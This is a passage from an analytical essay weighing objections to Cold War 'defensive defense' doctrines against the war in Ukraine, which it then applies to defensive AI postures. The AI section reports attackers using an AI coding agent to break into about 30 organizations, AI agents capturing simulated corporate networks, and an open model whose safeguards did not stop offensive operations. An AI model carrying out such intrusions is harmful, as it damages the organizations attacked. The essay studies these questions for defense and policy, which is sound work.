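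Stratmann replied that the critics had misread the manual. He argued that "preemptive strikes" referred to options for a corps or division commander who was already at war, not to starting a war. Magenheimer pointed out that the US Seventh Army had only four divisions, three brigades and two regiments in Europe, too few for a major offensive. Mobilizing NATO also required decisions by the governments and constitutional bodies of many countries, so a surprise attack by the alliance was close to impossible. Stratmann thought NATO had long had the "structural inability to attack" that West German reformers demanded.

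The Office of Technology Assessment went further and argued that FOFA would make a crisis safer. NATO was weakest while American troops were still landing and collecting their equipment from storage. Moscow had an incentive to attack then with whatever forces were ready and bring up the rest later. If NATO could destroy the bridges and trains that the rest would use, Soviet commanders would have to bring more divisions forward before attacking. That would give NATO warning and give diplomats more time.

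Follow-On Forces Attack (FOFA) was a good answer to the fear of a planned attack, but a less convincing one for a war that neither side wanted. Soviet generals who expected NATO to bomb the Oder bridges would have had a reason to move their divisions across early in any crisis, even if Moscow meant only to defend itself. NATO would have seen those divisions arrive close to the border and could have taken them for an invasion force. In 1986, members of the North Atlantic Assembly, a body of parliamentarians from the allied countries, told American officials that Americans thought the central front was like 1938, while Europeans thought it was more like 1914. FOFA would probably have helped against an opportunistic aggressor like Hitler, but it could have made things worse among governments that mobilized because they were afraid of each other.

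Much also depended on how exposed the weapons were, as with nuclear forces. A crew can hide a truck-mounted rocket launcher in a wood and move it after each salvo, so it has much less reason to fire early than an air force that expects to lose its runways. The charge of instability therefore applies more to attack aircraft and exposed long-range missiles than to the short-range rockets that the West Europeans preferred.

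### Why the objection depends on the others

NATO could not have adopted the SAS web or Afheldt's net and also kept all of FOFA and AirLand Battle. This conflict counts against the two defensive models only if NATO needed the capabilities it would have given up. NATO could have managed without striking later Soviet waves if the web could have held against each one, and if it could not, the objection to the web would be that weakness rather than its conflict with FOFA. Likewise, whether NATO needed AirLand Battle's counterattacks depends on the arguments about retaking ground and ending a war, and whether it needed to strike Eastern Europe depends partly on the arguments about punishment.

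The conflict with FOFA is most clearly linked to the problem of the attacker's safe base. The SAS plan would have left that base untouched, while FOFA was NATO's conventional means of striking it. Giving up deep strikes would therefore have been a real loss, though SAS could have reduced it by adding long-range weapons to the web.

Adding long-range missiles would not have broken the basic rule of defensive defense, since missiles cannot occupy a country, but it would have conflicted with the designers' wish to give Moscow no reason to fear a sudden strike. Unterseher distinguished between a neighbor that looks too strong and one that looks ready to strike first. An army with the web and a few hundred long-range missiles might have looked like the second kind, because it could have hit airfields in East Germany without warning, even though it could not have invaded.

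The objection's point about the alliance stands on its own. The Americans were unlikely to reshape their army around a West German design, and a country that left FOFA to its allies would still have benefited from strikes it had refused to carry out. West German critics might also have faced a version of an argument their own government had made. In 1986 a senior West German general told American officials that Bonn would reject deep-strike missiles deployed only in the American sectors, because the Soviets would shift their attack to the sectors without them. A web in the West German sectors alone would have invited the same argument from Belgium and the Netherlands if it had worked well, or from Bonn's own generals if it had worked badly.

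## How the objections fare against the war in Ukraine

No army attacked across the central front, so the nearest test of the objections is the war in Ukraine, which Russia escalated to a full-scale invasion on February 24, 2022. Both armies started with mostly Soviet-designed equipment, and Russia first tried to win with fast armored columns, as NATO had feared the Soviets would. The war was still going on in December 2026, when Bern reported in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (2026) that Russia was stepping up its attacks on Kyiv and other cities.

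### What the war can test

Ukraine did not have a defensive-defense force. By Unterseher's figures, it started the war with about 180,000 soldiers in its army, another 70,000 in its National Guard and about 900,000 reservists to call on. It also had tanks, heavy artillery and combat aircraft. The war can help show whether scattered missile teams stop tanks, or how hard it is to retake a fortified strip, but it cannot show how the full SAS design would have performed.

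The invasion was also much smaller than the one NATO expected. Unterseher puts the first wave at 90 to 110 battalion groups of 700 to 900 men, or at most 100,000 men plus heavy artillery. In the 1980s about 57 Warsaw Pact divisions were stationed in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Ukraine is more than twice the size of West Germany, so its army could fall back 100 km and still have most of the country behind it.

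Neither side has controlled the air. Russia began the war with more than 1,300 tactical combat aircraft and Ukraine with just under a hundred, but Ukrainian antiaircraft missiles kept Russian pilots from gaining more than local superiority. The war therefore does not show whether an attacker with control of the air could destroy an infantry net by bombing it, or whether a defender with control of the air could stop an invasion on the roads.

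Russia has nuclear weapons, and Ukraine has had none since it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory under a 1994 agreement in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The war therefore offers little evidence about deterrence between two nuclear alliances, but a good deal about what a nuclear power does when the country it attacked strikes back.

### The ground lost at the start

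Russia took most of the land it now holds either in 2014, when it annexed Crimea and Russian-backed forces seized part of the Donbas, the industrial region in the east, or in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. Russian troops advanced from Crimea, took Melitopol and the city of Kherson within about a week, and later linked up with the forces in the Donbas. In the north they drove some 100 km from the Belarusian border to the suburbs of Kyiv before withdrawing around the beginning of April.

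According to Unterseher, Russia still held almost a fifth of Ukraine at the beginning of 2024, an area nearly half the size of West Germany. It has added little since. The analytical website Re: Russia put Russian gains in 2025 at no more than 4,000 to 5,000 square km, about the same as the year before. The gains of both years together amount to about 1.5 percent of Ukraine. *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 9, 2025* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, gives a similar figure for 2025, 0.77 percent.

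Afheldt's critics warned that a defender would struggle to win back ground he gave up early, and so far they have been right in Ukraine. Mengelkamp and Vincent, who favor defensive models, agree on this point. They think that once a front has frozen, a country that did not defend itself near the border will very probably lose large areas for good.

But Ukraine lost the south because it had few troops there and left bridges from Crimea standing, not because it had chosen a deep defense. The Russians met little resistance where they were easiest to stop. Mines, obstacles and infantry near the border, as Hannig and von Müller proposed, would have addressed that weakness more directly than a tank force held far to the rear. The objection about territory therefore applies to any army that begins its defense late. Even in the north, which Ukraine recovered within weeks, Russian troops killed hundreds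 of civilians in Bucha before they left.

### Breaking through a thin defense

Ukraine defended Kyiv partly with troops who resembled Afheldt's techno-commandos. Unterseher describes how light, well-armed infantry turned a Russian airborne landing at Hostomel airport outside the capital into a disaster. The same troops then attacked the armored columns strung out along a few main roads, and in the first half of April they drove the invaders out of the region.

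A Soviet army in Germany would have been a harder target than the Russian force at Kyiv. The Russians expected no serious resistance, did little reconnaissance and brought supplies for a short campaign. They seldom sent infantry ahead to clear the missile teams, which is how critics expected the Soviets to break a net of them. Two Ukrainian artillery brigades did much of the damage, which fits the SAS view that missile teams need artillery support. The battle is good evidence that tanks cannot simply drive through a countryside full of armed infantry, but much weaker evidence about a prepared assault.

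The summer of 2023 was a better test, with the roles reversed. Ukraine attacked in the south with brigades that NATO countries had trained and partly equipped, hoping to cut Russia's land route to Crimea. The Russians had spent the previous six months building a defense in depth. Their minefields slowed the Ukrainian columns, and artillery, missile teams and helicopters destroyed vehicles that bunched up in the cleared lanes. In about five months the Ukrainians advanced less than 20 km on the main axis, far short of the Sea of Azov.

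This defense had a lot in common with the opening phases of the battle SAS had imagined. But it had far more troops and guns behind it than the web would have had, and Ukraine attacked without control of the air. The result supports the principle of the web but doesn't show that the web would have had enough troops and guns.

Drones have since made massed attacks even harder. In June 2026 the Institute for the Study of War described a "kill zone" within 15 to 25 km of the front, where drones endangered any soldier or vehicle. Neither army had been able to mass the troops or heavy equipment for a large breakthrough within 30 km of the front. Russian infantry mostly advanced in groups of one to three men who tried to slip past the defenders. According to Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, both sides had moved back to a zone 20 to 50 km behind the line and reorganized around these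 small groups.

Russian losses have risen while Russia's territorial gains have shrunk. The October figures come from Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), and the November figures from Saillofest's *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (2026). The last column shows casualties divided by land taken.

| Period | Land Russia took (sq km) | Net change (sq km) | Russian casualties | Casualties per sq km taken |
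|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,000–5,000 | — | over 400,000 | about 100 |
| October 2026 | 140 | −27 | 54,400 | about 390 |
| November 2026 | 196 | under +20 | over 68,000 | about 350 |

The October casualty figure comes from the Ukrainian General Staff, which has an interest in high numbers. If the true figure were half as large, Russia would still have taken almost 200 casualties for each square kilometer. Analysts also measure the front differently. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, found that Russia had a net loss of ground in each of the six weeks to November 30, whereas the institute's data show a small Russian gain for November. The newsletter judged that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had very likely run out of strength.

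All this counts heavily against the claim that an armored attacker will always cut through a thin line. In the 1980s SAS had planned for small attack drones guided through an optical fiber, and Russia and Ukraine now use such drones in large numbers because the enemy cannot jam them. But the drones of 1988 were few and expensive, so the web would have had to stop the Soviet army with mines, mortars and missiles.

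A thin defense can also fail when the enemy cuts off its supplies, a danger that the debate of the 1980s largely overlooked. Conetta and Knight listed three ways to break a net, and this was not one of them. In 2025, Russia struck the supply roads just behind the front around the Donbas city of Pokrovsk for months, then sent small groups between the weakened Ukrainian positions. The Institute for the Study of War thought that the resulting advances also depended on large numbers of troops taken from other sectors. SAS had planned hidden depots, stocked before the war. These might have been enough for the short battle the group expected, but a front that has to hold for years needs deliveries by truck, which drones can attack.

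Surveillance is also a problem for the spider. SAS counted on massing hundreds of tanks against a stalled column, but neither army in Ukraine has been able to concentrate on that scale so close to the front. For Mengelkamp and Vincent, a central question for future research is whether the net could shield the mobile force from constant observation and precise strikes, because the model's main advantage depends on it. The camouflage and false signals in the SAS plan would help, but the cheap drones now over the battlefield are a much harder test than anything SAS prepared for. The defender might need the tanks less, though, if the attacker cannot form columns either.

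### Kharkiv in 2022 and the south in 2023

Ukraine's most successful offensive came in September 2022, nine months before its most disappointing one. Within weeks, Ukrainian forces recovered several thousand square kilometers southeast of Kharkiv. According to Unterseher, precise artillery and rocket fire first destroyed command posts, key positions and supply points. Light infantry and special forces then pushed through weak points in off-road vehicles and on motorbikes, with help from local fighters. Armored units guarded the flanks, and reserves kept up the advance.

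Unterseher takes Kharkiv as a sign that a counterattack does not always need heavy armor. As chair of SAS, he had reason to favor that conclusion, and mechanized brigades also took part in the advance. The weakness of the Russian line probably mattered more. Moscow had sent many of its better units south, where Ukraine had announced an offensive toward Kherson, and had left the Kharkiv sector to tired, scattered troops without deep fortifications.

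In 2023 Ukraine had more modern tanks than in 2022 but took far less ground. The difference fits Frandsen's finding that counteroffensives work against an attacker who has overreached. It also strengthens the fear that defensive defense would cope badly with an invader who takes a strip of land and then stops. Russia needed only about six months to make its strip too hard to retake, and even an army with many more tanks than SAS planned might have failed to retake it.

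In March 2024, Unterseher accepted that Ukraine had no option but a counteroffensive if it wanted its territory back. Ukraine had already lost a fifth of its land, and his own model was never meant to provide the means to retake it. He doubted that a counteroffensive would succeed even with better Western weapons, because large attacks by 100 or more tanks, working closely with infantry and artillery, demanded more practice than he thought Ukraine could soon get. If it did succeed, he worried that the army might go on across the Russian border.

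Ukraine has since looked for slower methods. RUSI, a defense research institute in London, reports in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that Ukrainian forces have begun to develop new ways of combining different arms in an attack. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes the institute's proposed model as an operation 30 km deep, with most of the fighting in a zone of 10 to 15 km. It has seven phases, which start with finding the enemy's air defenses, jammers and artillery and then isolating the sector.

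Ukraine had modest success in 2026. Saillofest reported that Russia lost about 300 square km more than it gained between March and November. Cole reported in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (2026) that a Ukrainian operation near Lyman, called Vivaldi, thwarted a Russian attempt to envelop the "fortress belt," the fortified cities that Russia must take to control the Donbas. But 300 square km is about a quarter of 1 percent of the occupied land, so at this rate Ukraine would need centuries to recover the rest.

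### Strikes on supply and on Russia itself

Ukraine has gained a good deal from hitting supplies behind the front, which the SAS force would have had little means of doing beyond the border. In the summer of 2022 Ukraine used American rocket launchers against ammunition depots and the bridges that supplied Russian troops on the west bank of the lower Dnipro. Those troops withdrew across the river in November, and Ukraine regained Kherson, the only regional capital it had lost since February, without having to break through. Unterseher regarded the withdrawal as Russia consolidating its position. That is compatible with the strikes having worked, since Russia would have had less reason to withdraw troops it could supply.

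The depots and bridges were the kind of fixed target NATO had wanted to hit with FOFA, though most were much closer to the front than the Oder bridges were to the West German border. Some of the depots and bridges would have been within the 50 km range of fire in von Müller's plan.

Longer-range attacks have helped indirectly. Justin Bronk, a RUSI analyst, explained in The Independent's *How Ukraine’s new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026) that strikes deep inside Russia had forced it to move air defenses away from the front. This allowed Ukraine to make more mid-range attacks. Huntington had expected a threat to Eastern Europe to tie down Soviet divisions in much the same way. Critical Threats reported that Russian forces had lost the initiative in much of the theater by the beginning of November 2026. Several things contributed, including Russia's failure to recruit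 enough soldiers to replace its losses, so it is hard to say how much the strikes achieved.

Ukrainian attacks on the Russian economy have done damage but have not ended the war. According to Hill's *Ukraine Update* (2026), Ukraine struck 60 targets in Russia in October 2026, a third of them in the oil and gas industry, and 58 in November, half of them in that industry. At the beginning of November, 90 percent of Russian filling stations had fuel, and by the end of the month only 46 percent were free of shortages. Diesel supplies, which matter more to the army, still met demand overall.

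In August 2024 Ukrainian troops also crossed into Russia's Kursk region and seized roughly 1,000 square km. President Zelensky proposed in February 2025 to exchange this land for occupied Ukrainian territory, the same bargain that NATO might have sought by seizing a strip of East Germany. Russia refused, and by that spring its army had retaken nearly all of the land. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, which supports Bolin's view that a defender can cross the border a short way without setting off a nuclear war. But Ukraine's advance never threatened the Russian state or its main forces, whereas an offensive through East Germany would have threatened the Soviet position in Europe.

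*Making defence European again*, a 2026 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, observes that 1.2 million Russian casualties have not changed Moscow's course and concludes that Europe needs more than a shield. Its plan is defensive but includes offensive operations to keep Russia from using its territory to launch attacks. This reflects the 1980s objection that a purely defensive force leaves the attacker a safe base, and Ukraine's strikes on the Kherson bridges and Russian supplies support that objection. The case for strikes meant only to punish is weaker. A government that has accepted so many casualties may also accept attacks on its refineries, and Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities since 2022 has not made Kyiv give in.

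Deterrence had failed before the fighting began. According to Unterseher, the Russian secret services told President Putin to expect no serious resistance, and he expected to win within days. Schulze had feared that Moscow would consider a conventional war calculable, and in 2022 it wrongly did. Small infantry teams are hard for an enemy to find but also easy to underestimate, so they may deter him less than they should. Minefields and bunkers at the border are a clearer warning.

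### The argument over how Europe should fight

European governments now have to consider fighting Russia with little American help, which has revived the debate of the 1980s. NATO's doctrine still lists the maneuver approach as one of its four enduring principles. Mengelkamp and Vincent want the Europeans to plan instead for positional defense, holding prepared ground and wearing the attacker down. They argue that the spider-in-the-web anticipated much of the defensive fighting in Ukraine, citing the survey of tactics in Watling and Reynolds's *Ukraine War Tactics In 2024* (2025).

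Much of Mengelkamp and Vincent's case concerns Europe's lack of the long-range missiles and live picture of the battlefield needed for large-scale maneuver. NATO gets both largely from the United States, and they estimate that Europe would need at least ten years to replace them. Strikes deep in Russia would also hit radars, headquarters and missile units that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so political leaders might forbid such strikes. Mengelkamp and Vincent admit that their alternative would mean a long and devastating war, but they see preparing for such a war as the best way to deter one. They leave open whether the SAS approach would still save money.

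Walshe (2025), by contrast, argues in *A European way of war* (*European View*) that Europe should keep NATO's maneuver approach and buy what it needs to fight that way. He warns that an unduly defensive war of attrition with conscript armies would play to Russia's strengths.

Unterseher estimated that by March 2024 Russia had about 340,000 dead and wounded and Ukraine about 160,000. Ukraine had a prewar population of 44 million and Russia has more than 140 million, so about one person in 275 had been killed or wounded in Ukraine and about one in 420 in Russia. Ukraine's losses were therefore heavier relative to its population, even though it had inflicted about twice as many casualties as it had suffered.

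The American political scientist Barry Posen points out, however, that Europe as a whole, if mobilized, would have three times Russia's population and many times its wealth. If the two sides suffered equal losses, Russia's would be three times as large relative to its population. Walshe's warning is more convincing if Russia's advantage is its tolerance for losses. Mengelkamp and Vincent partly concede this, noting that an authoritarian government can hold a society together with coercion, propaganda and money in a way democracies cannot. Russia's tolerance still has limits, since by late 2026 it was losing soldiers faster than it could recruit them.

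Posen's position shows that the two approaches can be combined. In 2021 he argued that Europe could defend itself if it prepared for a defensive war of attrition. In a 2025 article he also called for a large mobile force of ground and air units in Poland, partly to repel Russian attacks on the Baltic states.

Finabel (2025), a coordinating body for European armies, came closer to Mengelkamp and Vincent. It warned that neither side in Ukraine had succeeded with maneuver tactics, and that even fully prepared European armies would probably not defeat a Russian attack quickly. The first claim goes too far, since Kharkiv was a success. *The Relevance Of Positional Warfare In The Manoeuvrist Approach* summarizes a better explanation from Stephen Biddle, who had tested the idea of a minimum troop density for the Pentagon. He expects wars to become attritional mainly when neither side is much more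 skilled than the other in using its forces. On that reasoning, Europe could not count on a war of maneuver just because it had trained for one. It would need a positional defense for the usual case and enough mobile forces to exploit an opening like Kharkiv or to counterattack before the enemy had dug in.

### The Baltic Defence Line

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are building something of this kind along their borders with Russia and Belarus. Their Baltic Defence Line will have barriers, mines and scattered fortified positions, and Estonia alone plans about 600 bunkers. In December 2025 all three countries left the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines. Mengelkamp and Vincent expect the line to wear down a Russian advance so that mobile NATO forces can defeat it, which is close to the division of labor between the web and the spider. NATO has since adopted the idea, although a static line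 goes strongly against classical maneuver theory.

The project differs from the SAS model in two important ways. The mobile force would consist largely of allied brigades that bring their own supplies and do not depend on the net. The three countries also want to keep long-range fire. The agreements they signed in January 2024 covered both obstacles and HIMARS, the American rocket launcher that Ukraine used against the Dnipro bridges. HIMARS can fire missiles 300 km or more, far enough to reach St. Petersburg from Estonia. A few brigades could not conquer Russia, so the line arguably meets the definition of defensive defense, but Moscow might still fear the missiles.

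Mengelkamp and Vincent find it unclear how the static and mobile parts are meant to work together. Supporters of maneuver want border troops just to delay the enemy while a reserve prepares a counterattack, whereas the Baltic governments want to stop the enemy at the border. A commander with only one mobile brigade nearby might have to choose between these plans within hours.

More brigades might not reach the Baltic states in time, because the only land route from Poland is the Suwałki corridor, which is about 65 km wide and lies between Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. If Russia attacked from both sides with drones like those used in Ukraine, kill zones of 15 to 25 km on each side would cover 30 to 50 km of that width. Much of the mobile force would therefore have to be in the Baltic states before a war began, which strengthens their governments' case for turning NATO's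 battalions there into brigades.

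## What the objections mean for purely defensive AI postures

A purely defensive AI posture is a policy of building AI to protect, detect and recover, but not to attack or sabotage others. A state or laboratory with this policy might use AI to find and fix software flaws, spot unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater, or protect power grids and hospitals from intruders. It might also give defenders access to its strongest models before anyone else. But it would not build tools for breaking into a rival's networks or wrecking a rival's AI projects. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly classes fraud detection as a defensive application of AI and automated hacking tools as an offensive one.

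Writers on AI strategy often draw comparisons with the Cold War, but mostly with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews many of these, including "Chips for Peace," a plan based on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" that would share the benefits of AI widely and restrict chips for states that stay out. A few authors come closer to the debate over defensive defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks together. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that rival powers deploy verified defensive systems on a very large scale. The other parallels below between AI and the West German models are inferences from the two debates, and the writers on AI do not draw them.

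### The harm done before a defense takes hold

The infantry nets let an invader in before stopping him, and some defensive uses of AI share that weakness. A health agency that uses AI to search wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material can raise the alarm only after people have caught the disease. If infections quadruple every week, a three-week delay leaves 64 times as many cases.

Software has a similar delay. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites research on flaws that attackers were using before anyone else knew of them. Such flaws stay open for a median of 9 days and an average of 34 after someone detects the attack. An intruder can copy a company's files in far less time, and the theft can't be undone, whereas a government might retake lost land.

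The obvious remedy is to defend at the border by fixing software flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it gave a small group of American organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than the public ones at finding flaws. They could use it only for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Mosk compared these organizations with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent.

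That last figure overstates the defenders' gain, because the number of exploited flaws had not changed when Mosk compared the same firms with large non-Chinese ones. Suppose a firm used to disclose 1,000 flaws, of which attackers exploited 14, and now discloses 2,500, of which they exploit 14. The share has fallen by 60 percent, but attackers have done as much damage as before. The study does show that publishing so many more flaws did not lead attackers to exploit more of them, which was a reasonable fear. Any larger benefit may take longer than a few months to appear, since defenders removed flaws that attackers had not yet found.

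Defenders must also fix the flaws they find. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn in *Sovereign by necessity?* that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them. Within a month of the launch, Anthropic's partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of which they had not yet disclosed. This is compatible with Mosk's finding that fixes came no more slowly. Firms often disclose a flaw only once they have a fix, so disclosure records would miss much of the backlog. The partners are also among the best-staffed software companies in the world. A hospital with old equipment may take months to install a patch, and Mosk could not observe whether users had installed the fixes.

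### One gap is enough

A Soviet commander could choose where to attack, while NATO had to guard the whole front. An intruder has the same advantage over the owner of a network, and AI has made each attempt cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organizations in 2025. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full AI attempt on a simulated company network at about £65.

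*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports on 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same systems. The defenders patched 54.3 percent of the flaws, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3 percent of cases. But when the defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion, as a hospital must, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Results like these can seem to conflict because people measure different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the balance between attack and defense, including relative spending, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of each side's task. For example, a defender can be ahead on the number of flaws patched and still lose its most important system.

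Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance changes as both sides invest more. Their simple models suggest that extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. On the ground, two small armies leave gaps that an attacker can drive through, and the defender can close them as both armies grow. The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side has the same chance, f, of finding any one of them. The attacker gets in if he finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If the two searches are independent, the chance of that is

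1 − (1 − f(1 − f))²⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

A defender who moves from the first row to the third works much harder but ends up much less safe, because the attacker has improved too. The extra effort makes the defender safer only in the bottom rows. Nobody knows which row describes today's software, and the number of flaws keeps changing. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that people with little expertise now use AI to write programs that end up in company systems, which adds new flaws while other people remove old ones.

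The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Two teams that use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which favors whoever searches first. That is the best argument for giving defenders early access. Glasswing also had the useful side effect of shifting outside researchers from the partners' code to other companies' code, much as the strongest sectors of a front can release troops to weaker ones. These researchers, who are paid for the flaws they find and did not have the model, reported 57 percent fewer flaws in the partners' code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

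A computer network has no rivers or hills to slow an intruder. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum who wants technology to favor defenders, has pointed to Switzerland's mountains as one reason for its success. A network's owner has to build the obstacles, for example by separating systems so that someone who enters one cannot easily reach the next. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how well models get past such obstacles, using a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. Mythos Preview captured it in three of ten attempts. By July 2026 the strongest closed models (those that their developers run on their own servers) succeeded six or seven times in ten. The network had no active defenders, so the test resembles an advance through the SAS web without its infantry.

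Depth helps most when each layer is good. An attacker who needs a gap in each of three systems gets through 61 percent of the time if he has an 85 percent chance of finding one in each, but only 0.6 percent of the time if that chance is 18 percent. These figures assume that the systems fail independently. Three layers built on the same software may share a flaw, which is the "monoculture" that SAS disliked in Afheldt's missile teams.

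Software can be copied, which gives both defenders and attackers advantages that armies in Germany did not have. NATO could not have sent one brigade to fifty sectors at once, but a software company can send the same patch to every customer in a day. This removes much of the problem of moving reserves. However, an attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used program has found a gap in the defenses of everyone who uses it.

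### Recovering without touching the attacker

An army without many tanks has trouble expelling an invader who has dug in. A network's owner can expel an intruder more easily because he controls the machines the intruder has entered. He can disconnect them, erase them and rebuild from clean copies. In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread through the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman later said that the company had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. Maersk did this without attacking any Russian computers, but it was also lucky, because a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline and preserved the only intact copy of a directory that the whole network needed.

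Rebuilding does not recover what an intruder has copied, which matters most for the AI models themselves. Unlike a captured tank, a stolen model can be duplicated, so the thief can run as many copies as his computers allow. He may then have the same tool that the defenders were counting on to find flaws first.

A purely defensive posture also leaves the attacker's computers safe, so he can try again, and at £65 an attempt he can afford to. But defensive work lasts longer in software than on the ground, because a patched flaw usually stays patched, while each assault weakens a minefield. Striking the attacker's base may also achieve little. In January 2021 police in several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers, but it was active again by November.

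AI companies have one way to reach an attacker's base that NATO lacked. The espionage group of 2025 was using Anthropic's model on Anthropic's servers, so the company could close its accounts. Closing accounts works only while attackers need models that a defender controls. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model meant for anyone to download. In a joint British and American assessment, it completed the 32-step network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Open models are worse than closed ones at attacking networks, but the gap is narrowing.

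### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

NATO's officers wanted an invader to fear losing more than his army. The nearest equivalent for AI is a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive lead in AI, because it would fear both what the rival could do with the AI and what would happen if the rival lost control of it. Each would therefore threaten to disable the other's project, by covertly degrading its training or, as a last resort, by attacking its data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction.

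NATO threatened to punish an invasion, whereas under MAIM a state would punish its rival for building something. A state with a purely defensive posture would therefore give up more than retaliation. If the danger is that a rival gets far ahead, the state could not prevent that by fixing its own software.

Critics doubt that MAIM would work. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment to attack, since he expects AI to advance through many small and uneven steps. Each side would therefore watch the other with growing suspicion and might strike by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's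 progress than the plan assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists requirements for such a scheme, including a level of progress that states can monitor and interrupt in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whatever strategists recommended, so the aim should be to turn that impulse into stable deterrence. They may be right about the impulse, but their argument does not make the threat of sabotage easier to carry out, and doubt that a threat would be carried out is what weakened NATO's nuclear guarantee.

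MAIM also conflicts with defense. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if an AI laboratory protected its training runs so well that covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. It calls this result dangerously unstable. In the 1980s, European strategists had a similar worry about stand-alone missile defenses. It is hard to see how a state could fully harden its data centers and also leave them open to deterrence by sabotage.

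Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would rely mainly on resilience, including dispersed data centers, much better computer security and plans for keeping a society running while parts of it are down. But his plan is not purely defensive, because he also wants each side to keep the ability to retaliate with many kinds of tools. He thinks guaranteed retaliation kept the nuclear peace. Most of the West German designers also kept a means of retaliation, a small nuclear force at sea to back up their infantry.

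Buterin goes further toward pure defense. *d/acc* (2025) restates his case for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone cause harm, and for keeping control of them decentralized. He does not propose threatening anyone, but he does want ways to slow AI development. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he proposed legal liability for people who build, deploy or use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" that would limit industrial-scale hardware. He suggested cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Unlike sabotage, the pause would apply to everyone at once, but it would need the cooperation of governments that may distrust each other.

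The LessWrong post *reply to vitalik on d acc* objects that d/acc depends on builders choosing only defensive technology, and on a culture that keeps rewarding them for it after its founders die. Incentives may well overcome that culture. The same objection applies to any laboratory that promises to stay defensive while its competitors sell more.

A state that renounces sabotage could still put pressure on a rival. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay by Drexler, borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which is a promise to punish that the other side may not believe, and a warning, which describes what the situation will lead to anyway. A government could warn, without needing any weapons, that an AI arms race is likely to end in a war that nobody can control. But a rival who expected to win quickly might ignore the warning, as Russia in 2022 ignored the likely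 consequences of a long war.

Laboratories have fewer choices than states because American law forbids a company to break into an attacker's computers, even to retrieve its own data. A laboratory can therefore be purely defensive without giving up much, since it relies on whatever deterrence its government provides, as an SAS battalion would have relied on NATO's.

### Defending forward and depending on an ally

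NATO's supporters of deep strikes wanted to attack Soviet reinforcements before they arrived, and American officials have reached a similar view of cyberattacks. In 2018 the US Department of Defense adopted a policy called "defend forward," which means disrupting hostile activity at its source before it reaches American networks. Around the elections that November, US Cyber Command reportedly cut the internet connection of a company in St. Petersburg that spread disinformation. Cyber Command also sends teams to other countries, at their invitation, to look for intruders in their networks. It sent one to Ukraine shortly before the 2022 invasion.

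Searching an ally's network with permission fits a purely defensive posture, since the team does on friendly ground what SAS wanted its cavalry to do. Cutting off a company in St. Petersburg is closer to FOFA, because it reaches into the opponent's territory to prevent an attack. A government that wanted only to defend itself could accept invited searches and refuse operations inside an opponent's territory. It would still benefit when Americans disrupted an attack aimed at it, as a West German web would have benefited from other countries' air strikes.

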